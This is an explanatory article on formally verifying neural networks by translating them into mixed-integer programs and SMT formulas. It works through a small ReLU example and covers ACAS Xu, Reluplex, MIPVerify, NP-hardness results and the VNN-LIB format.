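# Verifying neural networks by translating them into forms that existing solvers handle

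## What does it mean to verify a neural network by translating it?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. It is part of formal verification, a field that has long done the same for computer programs and microchips. Most methods translate the network into a form that existing solvers can handle: an optimisation problem with some whole-number variables, a logical formula, a computation on geometric shapes, a system of polynomial constraints, or a hybrid automaton (a model in which discrete modes alternate with stretches of continuous motion). The solver's result for the translated form must then support a conclusion about the network.

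### The network and the requirement

After training, a network's weights are fixed, so the network is an ordinary function from one list of numbers to another. Each layer multiplies the values v from the previous layer by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases) and applies an activation function to each resulting number. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A layer that uses it outputs ReLU(Wv + b). The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an older activation that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The last layer usually has no activation.

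Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

It has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLUs and one output that adds them up. Every bias is 0.

A property, or specification, is a statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". An example for the small network is that y is at most 2.5 for every input in the allowed square. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ gets the same label as x.

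The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype replaced its 2-gigabyte lookup table with 45 neural networks that fit in under 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and one output score for each of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strong left". The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) expressed the expected behaviour of these networks as formal properties. One requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead. Another requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not exceed 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow, meaning at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or slower,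 while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster.

Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues call insufficient to prove that a network has no faulty behaviour between the tested points. In the small network, for example, the property "y is at most 1.99" is false, but the inputs that violate it fill only about a quarter of one per cent of the square, so a hundred random tests would miss them all nearly four times in five. Faults can be even harder to find in networks with more inputs: one confined to the top tenth of the range in each of five inputs occupies one part in 100,000 of the input space, and with a hundred inputs the share is one part in 10^100. Testing every possible input is also infeasible, because five 32-bit numbers have 2^160 combinations.

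### From property to query

Translation methods look for a violation and try to show that there is none. For the small network, the query has a variable for each intermediate value:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = a1 + a2, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1]
- y > 2.5, the negation of the property

The solver searches for numbers that satisfy all of these lines at once. If none exist, no input violates the property. If the solver finds some, x1 and x2 are a candidate counterexample, and running the network on them shows whether it is real. The sums are linear, so any solver can handle them easily. Translations differ mostly in how they express the second line, the ReLUs. Some methods instead work forwards through the network, computing a set that contains every possible output and checking whether it touches the forbidden region.

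Because the query has the same shape whichever solver receives it, tools can share files. The network goes into an ONNX file (Open Neural Network Exchange), which stores a model as a graph of operations with its weights. The ONNX specification treats a model in use as a stateless function, one that should give the same output whenever it gets the same input, random-number operations aside. The property goes into a VNN-LIB file, a short text in the bracketed notation of SMT-LIB, the standard query language of logic solvers. After a line with the version number, the file for the small network would run:

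```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

These assertions describe a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's annual contest, which follows the same convention. Each problem consists of a network file, a property file and a time limit. When a tool reports a violation, the organisers ignore the output value it gives, run the network on the reported input themselves and judge by the result. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

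The file above uses version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced on 14 December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version had no formal grammar, and solvers came to accept incompatible dialects. It also allowed only one network, with one input and one output, so users who wanted to verify a property comparing two networks, or two runs of the same network, first had to merge them into a single file. Nor did it define the mathematical problem that a query stands for. Version 2.0 fixes all three problems, but the meaning of a query still depends on the meaning of the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. The paper therefore defines the language in terms of an abstract interface that lists what any network format must provide, and leaves each ONNX version to fill it in. By writing "real"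 in the file, the user permits the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers, although the computer that runs the network will round at every step.

### What an answer is worth

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown" for a given property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property for which it returns "true" really is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true property. In practice, completeness assumes enough time and a type of network that the verifier supports. Either quality is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, for example, and Szász and colleagues point out that a program is complete if it searches for counterexamples with a heuristic and returns "true" when it finds none, because a true property has no counterexamples.

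A method's translation determines which of the two it can offer. The solutions of an exact encoding are precisely the network's input-output pairs over the real numbers. An over-approximation includes all of those pairs and possibly others. A relaxation is an over-approximation that replaces hard constraints with easier ones, such as linear inequalities. A translation can also leave out some of the network's behaviours. Katz and colleagues describe narrowing a variable's range very slightly so that a ReLU can take only one of its two states, which makes the search faster but leaves part of the input set unexamined.

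| Translation | Solver finds no violation | Solver finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact encoding | The property holds | Real counterexample |
| Over-approximation | The property holds | Possibly spurious: run the network on it |
| Under-approximation | Nothing follows | Real counterexample |

In the small network, each ReLU is either active (its input is at least 0 and passes through) or inactive (it outputs 0), so there are four cases. If both are active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only the first is active, y = x1 + x2, and if only the second is active, y = x1 − x2; both are at most 2. If neither is active, y = 0. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, so the maximum is 2 and the property "y is at most 2.5" holds.

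Interval arithmetic, the over-approximation that needs the least computation, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. It adds two intervals by adding their lower bounds and adding their upper bounds. It subtracts an interval by negating its bounds, swapping them and adding the result. It applies ReLU by replacing negative bounds with 0. Since x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1], x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, both intervals are [0, 2], and their sum is [0, 4]. The resulting bound, y ≤ 4, is correct but neither proves nor refutes the property.

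The slack arises because the intervals don't record that the same x2 feeds both neurons. The first ReLU reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so no input brings both to 2. Both neurons are also unstable, meaning their inputs can be negative or positive over the input set, so neither state can be ruled out in advance for either neuron.

Cutting the square into strips tightens the bound. If x2 lies between l and u, then x1 + x2 is at most 1 + u and x1 − x2 is at most 1 − l, so y is at most 2 + (u − l). Four strips of width 0.5 give a bound of exactly 2.5, which proves the property using intervals alone. This is the simplest form of branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. The number of strips needed depends on how tight the claim is. Proving y ≤ 2.01 this way takes 200 strips, and no finite number proves y ≤ 2, although it is true.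 With n inputs, ten cuts along each make on the order of 10^n boxes. Splitting on the states of the ReLUs works better here because it ends after the four cases of the hand calculation, but for n unstable ReLUs the number of cases can reach 2^n.

### Why no translation removes the difficulty

A network without activation functions has no cases to go through. It computes an affine map (a linear one plus a constant), and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that each verification question about it is then a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues showed that with ReLUs, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give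 a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause is true, where a clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with parts p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 0 if all three parts are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network's output is the sum of the clause values. With m clauses, the output can reach m only if some assignment satisfies them all, so anyone who can verify "the output stays below m" can also solve the puzzle.

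However, a network's inputs are real numbers, and the 2017 proof handled them incorrectly. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that the component meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1 also accepts every value in between. They replaced it with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that every "yes" answer has short evidence. The original proof used the violating input as evidence, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. Once the pattern is known, every ReLU becomes a linear equation with a sign condition, and a linear program finds a matching input or shows that there is none. With these repairs, the theorem holds as originally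 stated. In the longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) obtain the missing bound on the digits as a by-product and confirm that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

One bad input is enough to show that a property is false, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every true property. To prove one, a solver may have to account for all the patterns.

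*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an even simpler reduction. Each node of a graph gets an input between 0 and 1. For each edge between nodes i and j, two ReLUs compute the distance between the two inputs as ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi), and the network's output is the sum of these distances. The largest possible output is the greatest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the nodes into two groups, and computing that number is a classic hard problem.

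So translation doesn't remove the difficulty of verification. If an encoding is exact and reasonably compact, the solver must handle an NP-complete problem. If the solver's problem is easy, as a linear program is, then either the encoding is inexact or there are exponentially many programs to solve (unless every NP problem turns out to be easy). Restricting attention to networks with few inputs helps only to a limited extent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that no algorithm's running time can grow much more slowly with the number of inputs than that of brute-force enumeration.

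These hardness results concern the worst network that an adversary could build, and networks made out of logic puzzles do not look much like trained ones. Soltanalian shows that the hardness does not always depend on perfectly aligned weights. Even after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. The theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

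A solver may not need to check most of the 2^300 cases for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues often found that once their solver had fixed the states of about 10% of the ReLUs, the states of the rest were determined. Solving time also depends heavily on the size of the input set, since a larger set generally leaves more ReLUs unstable. The same solver took 6 seconds to prove local robustness around one test point for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1.

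## How does a network become a mixed-integer program?

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1, which makes the problem NP-hard in general. But companies use MILPs to plan routes, schedules and production, so engineers have spent decades improving the solvers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that better algorithms and faster hardware have together made the best solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

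Linear constraints alone cannot describe a ReLU. If two points satisfy them, so does every point on the line segment between the two. The graph of h = ReLU(z) contains (−2, 0) and (2, 2) but not their midpoint, (0, 1). Adding a variable that must be 0 or 1 solves this, because its value can select one of the graph's two straight pieces.

### The big-M encoding

Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, so that the neuron is unstable. Let h be its output and let a be a new variable. (The query in the previous section used a1 and a2 for the ReLU outputs; from here on they are h1 and h2.) The encoding is:

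- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≤ u·a
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the last inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0, and h ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. The remaining inequality, h ≤ z − l, holds anyway because z is at least l. If a = 1, then h ≤ z and h ≥ z force h to equal z, h ≥ 0 gives z ≥ 0, and h ≤ u holds anyway. Over the real numbers, the solutions are therefore exactly the input-output pairs of the ReLU, although solvers round and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints. A stable neuron needs no new variable, since either h = z or h = 0 describes it.

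Both ReLUs of the small network have inputs in [−2, 2], so l = −2 and u = 2. Instead of stating "y > 2.5" as a constraint, it is convenient to maximise y and compare the result with 2.5:

```
maximise  h1 + h2
h1 >= 0,  h1 >= x1 + x2,  h1 <= x1 + x2 + 2(1 - a1),  h1 <= 2*a1
h2 >= 0,  h2 >= x1 - x2,  h2 <= x1 - x2 + 2(1 - a2),  h2 <= 2*a2
x1 and x2 in [-1, 1],  a1 and a2 in {0, 1}
```

The name "big-M" comes from an older habit of writing one large constant M in place of both −l and u. The encoding is exact for any valid bounds, however loose, but bounds that are too narrow make it unsound. With u = 1, for example, it would exclude the input (1, 1), where x1 + x2 = 2.

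### Relaxing and branching

To solve a MILP, a solver begins by dropping the whole-number requirement and letting a take any value from 0 to 1. The result is a linear program. Its upper limit on h is the smaller of u·a, which rises with a, and z − l(1 − a), which falls. The limit is highest where the two are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l), and there it is

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, and is called the triangle relaxation or the Planet relaxation. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes the mixed-integer formulation as the root of many verification algorithms. Much of the field's later work develops faster ways to compute with this triangle or a shape close to it.

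In the small network, the inequality becomes h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so y is at most 3. This bound is tighter than the 4 from interval arithmetic because x2 cancels, but it doesn't prove that y is at most 2.5.

Looser bounds make the triangle larger. If l were −10 and u were 10, the relaxation would give only y ≤ x1 + 10, or 11, although the encoding with whole-number a would still have the same solutions. The method's speed therefore depends heavily on l and u, because a weak relaxation leaves more cases to search.

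Branch and bound closes the remaining gap. The solver fixes one of the binary variables to 0 and then to 1, and solves the relaxation again in each case:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |

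When x1 + x2 is negative or 0, h1 is 0 and the bound falls to 2, so the solver can close that case without splitting on h2. In the other case the bound stays at 3, because at (1, 1) the relaxed h2 can still be 1 when its true value is 0. Splitting on h2 lowers the bound to 2 in both halves. The search tree ends with three leaves after five linear programs. It proves y ≤ 2.5 and also the tighter bound y ≤ 2, which no finite number of interval strips could prove.

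If a solver stops early, such as at its time limit, the largest bound among the open cases is still a valid upper bound on y, though a weaker one than a finished run would give.

### How tight bounds made the method practical

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made the encoding much faster, mostly by tightening the bounds l and u. Their verifier, MIPVerify, first bounds each ReLU's input with interval arithmetic. If these bounds don't show that the neuron is stable, it solves linear programs to get tighter ones. It computes all bounds for the small neighbourhood of the image under test instead of for every possible image, and it keeps l and u separate instead of using the larger of −l and u for both.

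Tjeng and his co-authors measured the effect of each choice by removing them one at a time in tests on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Skipping the interval step raised the average to 7.8 seconds, and computing bounds over all possible images raised it to 58 seconds. Using a single M in place of l and u raised it to 4,598 seconds, most of which was spent computing the bounds, because each layer's loose bounds feed into the next.

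This speed let Tjeng and colleagues calculate the exact share of test images for which some small change makes the classifier wrong, which had previously only been estimated. For the same MNIST classifier, with each pixel allowed to move by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard gradient-based attack had succeeded on 4.11% of images, and the best earlier proofs had shown only that the share was at most 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues found either a counterexample or a proof for every image, which put the exact share at 4.38%. The whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors, and the solver never had to branch for more than 95% of the images.

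The number of ReLUs was a poor guide to how hard a network was to verify. That classifier has 4,804 of them, but on average only 121 were unstable around a given image. A second network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. A network with just 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds, and the solver ran out of time on 16% of images. Yet the method took only 15 seconds per image on a network with 107,496 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and left only 0.31% of cases undecided. But its designers had trained that network to be easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of the test images even without any perturbation.

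Small changes to a network can therefore make verification much faster. In the 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and his co-authors set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's weights to zero. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on ordinary test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

### Stronger constraints

The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of a ReLU if only the range of z is known. But z is a sum of inputs, and the big-M constraints don't account for which input values produced it. At the input (1, −1), x1 + x2 is 0, so the true h1 is 0, but the relaxation allows h1 to be as large as 1. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that this error can grow with the number of inputs. For a ReLU that adds up 100 inputs,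 each in [−1, 1], the error reaches 50 at the corners where half the inputs are 1 and half are −1.

They remove the error with a family of inequalities, one for each subset I of the neuron's inputs. If the neuron has weights w_i and bias b, and each input x_i lies between L_i and U_i (with the two swapped wherever w_i is negative), then

```
h <= sum over i in I of  w_i * (x_i - L_i * (1 - a))
     + (b + sum over i not in I of  w_i * U_i) * a
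```

When I contains none or all of the inputs, this reproduces the two upper limits of the big-M encoding. The other subsets give new limits. For h1 and the subset containing only x2, the a's cancel and leave h1 ≤ 1 + x2. This holds because x1 is at most 1, so x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, which is never negative. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, so a single linear program now proves the property without branching.

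Anderson and colleagues prove that, with inputs ranging over a box, no relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter than this one. Across a whole network, errors can still build up from one neuron to the next, although they happen not to in the small network. A neuron with n inputs has 2^n constraints, too many to write down for a layer that reads hundreds of pixels. The solver therefore starts with the big-M constraints, solves the relaxation, adds the inequality that the solution violates most, and repeats. Finding that inequality takes time proportional to n, because the solver can decide for each input separately whether it belongs in I.

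An older formulation is equally tight and needs few constraints, but it gives every neuron its own copy of all its inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, this formulation would have 13,055 continuous variables, compared with 305 for big-M.

The tests used two MNIST networks with 692 ReLUs each, 100 images per network and a limit of 30 minutes per image. On the network with ordinary training, big-M averaged 1,233 seconds and failed to finish on 79 images. Adding the new inequalities reduced the average to 174 seconds, while the formulation with copied inputs averaged 890 seconds. The other network was trained with a penalty that favours small weights, and its averages were 435 seconds for big-M and 9 seconds with the new inequalities. Bounds alone showed that 73% of the ReLUs in this network were stable, compared with 28% in the ordinary network.

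### Binary variables for only some neurons

A tighter relaxation reduces branching, but hard cases can still have hundreds of unstable neurons. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) give binary variables to a few neurons and use the triangle relaxation for the rest. This method, which they call partial MILP, gives an over-approximation.

To make up for the lost precision, they go layer by layer and solve a small MILP for the lower and upper bound of every neuron, choosing the binary variables separately each time. The tighter bounds shrink the triangles in the next layer. For fully connected networks, they use about 48 binary variables for each neuron in the second layer, 21 in the third and 11 in the fourth, and 14 for each output.

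The crucial step is choosing which neurons to make exact. For each bound, the method solves one linear program with every ReLU relaxed and uses the solution to score the neurons. A neuron's score is the difference between its relaxed output and what the ReLU would produce, multiplied by the weight that connects the neuron to the target. For neurons further back, the method estimates how the correction would pass through the layer in between. A score of 0 guarantees that making that neuron alone exact would not improve the bound.

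In the small network, suppose the linear program returns the input (1, 1) with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The value of h1 is correct, so it scores 0, while h2 should be 0 and scores 1. The score is only an upper limit on how much the bound improves. Making h2 exact and leaving h1 relaxed still gives a bound of 3, because the solver can choose the input (1, −1), where the relaxation lets h1 exceed its correct value. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, this scoring reached the same precision with 4 binary variables as an older rule based on weights and ranges reached with 24.

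Their full verifier first runs α,β-CROWN for a short time. This branch-and-bound tool processes many branches in parallel on graphics processors and had won four annual verification competitions in a row. The verifier then applies partial MILP to whatever remains undecided. The table covers the first 100 images of each dataset. It gives the share of images for which each tool neither proved nor refuted robustness, and the average time per image.

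| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, limit 2,000 s | With partial MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |

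The convolutional network has about two million parameters. Liao and colleagues chose these networks because they are hard for branch and bound, so the gains would be smaller on an average benchmark. A variant of the competing tool that computes early bounds with full MILPs came much closer on the smaller networks, leaving 13% undecided on the 500-ReLU network and 9% on the 1,000-ReLU one, but it could not handle the two largest networks.

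Some neurons need no binary variable. When a solver minimises y in the small network, it pushes h1 and h2 down until they meet h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z, where they equal the true ReLU outputs, so a linear program is exact. Only maximising y can push them above those outputs, towards the top of the triangle. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) generalise this in *SART*. In the last hidden layer, each unstable neuron needs a binary variable for either the output's lower bound or its upper bound, but not both, which halves the total. They also prove that no such saving is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier works around this limit by treating each layer in turn as if it were the last and passing the tighter bounds forward. It cut running time by up to 58% compared with MIPVerify.

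### What remains hard

The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of binary variables. Liao and her co-authors varied that number for the third layer of the 500-ReLU network on one image. With no binary variables, computing the layer's bounds took 2.6 seconds, and the average distance between a neuron's lower and upper bound was 1.76. With 20, it took 42 seconds and the distance fell to 1.15. With 29, it took 373 seconds and the distance was 1.00, and with all 116 it took 3,300 seconds and the distance was 0.90. Solving a full MILP of the same network, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, proved only 40% of images robust. Attacks failed on 90% of images, so up to 90% could be robust.

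Those are all local properties. For a property that covers all inputs, almost every ReLU is unstable, and Liao and her co-authors leave such properties to future work.

The encoding also requires every layer to be piecewise linear. Convolutions, average pooling, maximum pooling and, once training is over, batch normalisation all meet this requirement. A sigmoid is curved, so a MILP needs a piecewise-linear approximation of it. Sixteen straight segments of width 1 approximate the sigmoid from −8 to 8 with an error of at most about 0.012. For the proof to apply to the original network, the encoding must allow for that error at every neuron, which makes it an over-approximation. Halving the segment width divides the error by four but doubles the number of segments the solver must choose among. A hybrid automaton can represent the curve without splitting it into segments.

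## How does a network become a logical formula for an SMT solver?

A mixed-integer program uses a 0-or-1 variable to choose between the two pieces of a ReLU. A logical formula can state the choice directly: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether some assignment of values makes such a formula true. Engineers widely use these solvers to analyse software, and several mature ones existed before anyone tried them on neural networks.

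### Satisfiability, with arithmetic added

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true. The 3-SAT puzzle is a special case. A SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values must follow, and then guesses another variable. For example, if a is false in the clause "a or b", then b must be true. When a clause can no longer be true, the solver goes back and changes a guess. If it has no guess left to change, the formula is unsatisfiable.

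Modern solvers also learn from each failure. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that amounts to these four clauses:

- not a, or b
- not a, or c, or e
- not b, or d
- not c, or not d

Suppose the solver guesses that e is false, makes some unrelated guesses and then guesses that a is true. The first three clauses force b, c and d to be true, and the last clause fails. Only the guesses about a and e caused this, so the solver adds the clause "not a, or e". It then discards the unrelated guesses and returns to the point where it guessed that e was false, where the new clause forces a to be false. The solver keeps this clause for the rest of the search, so the same failure cannot recur in another branch.

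An SMT formula mixes such clauses with statements from a theory, here arithmetic on real numbers. The solver treats each statement, such as z ≥ 0, as a true/false variable, and a SAT engine searches over the choices. A separate theory solver checks whether the chosen statements can all hold at once. For linear statements, this check is a linear program with nothing to maximise. If the statements clash, the theory solver returns the ones responsible, and the SAT engine adds a clause that forbids the combination. This architecture is called DPLL(T), after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the basic SAT procedure in the early 1960s, with T for theory.

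### The small network as a formula

In SMT-LIB, where `ite` means "if, then, else", the query for the small network is as follows, once the variables have been declared:

```
(assert (and (>= x1 (- 1.0)) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= x2 (- 1.0)) (<= x2 1.0)))
(assert (= z1 (+ x1 x2)))
(assert (= z2 (- x1 x2)))
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= z1 0.0) z1 0.0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (>= z2 0.0) z2 0.0)))
(assert (= y (+ h1 h2)))
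(assert (> y 2.5))
```

Let p1 stand for "z1 ≥ 0" and p2 for "z2 ≥ 0". If the solver also knows from interval arithmetic that h1 and h2 are at most 2, the search can run like this:

| Step | Choices in force | Consequence | Learned clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess: p1 is false | h1 = 0, so y = h2 ≤ 2 | p1 |
| 2 | p1 is true; guess: p2 is false | h2 = 0, so y = h1 ≤ 2 | p2 |
| 3 | p1 and p2 are true | y = 2·x1 ≤ 2 | None: unsatisfiable |

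Each consequence contradicts y > 2.5. By step 3 the solver has no guesses left to change, so the property holds. The contradiction in step 2 doesn't depend on p1, so the learned clause involves only p2. In a larger network, the solver might have split on many other neurons first. Plain branch and bound would have to rule out the same case again under each of those splits, but the learned clause rules it out under all of them.

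A general-purpose solver can use the bounds h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2 only if someone adds them to the formula. Without them, no constraint links h2 to the inputs until the solver picks a branch of the second if-then-else, so setting h1 to 0 produces no contradiction. The solver therefore has to go through all four combinations. Katz and colleagues report that the number of cases also grows exponentially in practice, which limits the direct encoding to very small networks.

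### The first attempts

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, worked on networks with sigmoid activations. A solver for linear arithmetic cannot process the sigmoid curve, so they cut the number line into pieces of width p and replaced the curve with steps. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across any piece. The formula therefore lets a neuron's output be anything from the sigmoid's value at the left end of the piece containing its input up to that value plus p/4.

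The formula over-approximates the network, so the tool NeVer runs each counterexample through the real network. If the counterexample is spurious, NeVer makes p smaller and tries again.

The network used to test NeVer predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its six joints. In the training data, this coordinate always lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and the network's typical error on unseen examples was only 0.024 metres. Yet in 7 seconds, after 12 rounds of refinement, NeVer found joint angles for which the prediction fell outside ±0.55 metres. It also proved, in 6 seconds, that no prediction falls outside ±0.575 metres. But the method did not scale beyond networks with 20 hidden neurons, according to Katz and colleagues.

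Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, addressed the missing bounds by adding a linear approximation of the whole network to the formula. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes how his tool, Planet, first computes an interval for every neuron, then builds the linear constraints from those intervals. This approximation is called the triangle relaxation, or the Planet relaxation. It allows Planet to infer the states of more neurons from the few it has fixed, much as a SAT solver propagates forced values. Planet also learns clauses from failed cases.

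### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues rebuilt the theory solver. Their tool, Reluplex, makes the ReLU a basic relation of the theory, alongside addition and ≤, so the formula for a network no longer needs an "or" for each neuron. To handle the new relation, they extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear programs.

Simplex keeps a value for every variable, starting at 0. These values always satisfy the equations, but they may violate the variables' upper and lower bounds. The method picks a variable that is out of bounds and brings it back by changing another variable that can move in the needed direction within its own bounds. Often it must first rearrange the equations, a step called a pivot. If a variable is out of bounds and none of the variables it depends on can move in the needed direction, the constraints have no solution.

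Reluplex treats the input z and the output h of a ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z). Once every variable is within its bounds, it looks for a pair in which h still differs from ReLU(z) and fixes it by changing z or h. This change may push other variables out of bounds, and simplex then corrects those.

The false property "y is below 1.5" shows how this works on the small network. The query asks for an input with y ≥ 1.5:

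| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y by raising h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h1 should be 0 |
| Raise z1 by raising x2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x2 is above 1 |
| Lower x2 and raise x1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | None |

The input (0.5, 1) is a real counterexample, and Reluplex can find it without splitting on either ReLU.

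For y > 2.5, no series of repairs can succeed. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and, when the count reaches 5, splits the search into z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0. Katz and colleagues chose 5 by experiment, but some limit is necessary to guarantee that the search ends.

Reluplex also uses the equations to tighten bounds as it goes. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case is impossible, and the tool checks which split was responsible. If eight splits are active and the fifth caused the conflict, it can undo the last three immediately. It computes with rounded floating-point numbers because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the rounding means its answers are not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

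### The collision-avoidance experiment

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on two of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They ran eight simple queries about whether one output could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 (SMT) | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 (SMT) | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices (SMT) | 2 of 8 | 1 s and 37 s |
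| MathSAT (SMT) | 2 of 8 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi (mixed-integer) | 3 of 8 | 1 s |
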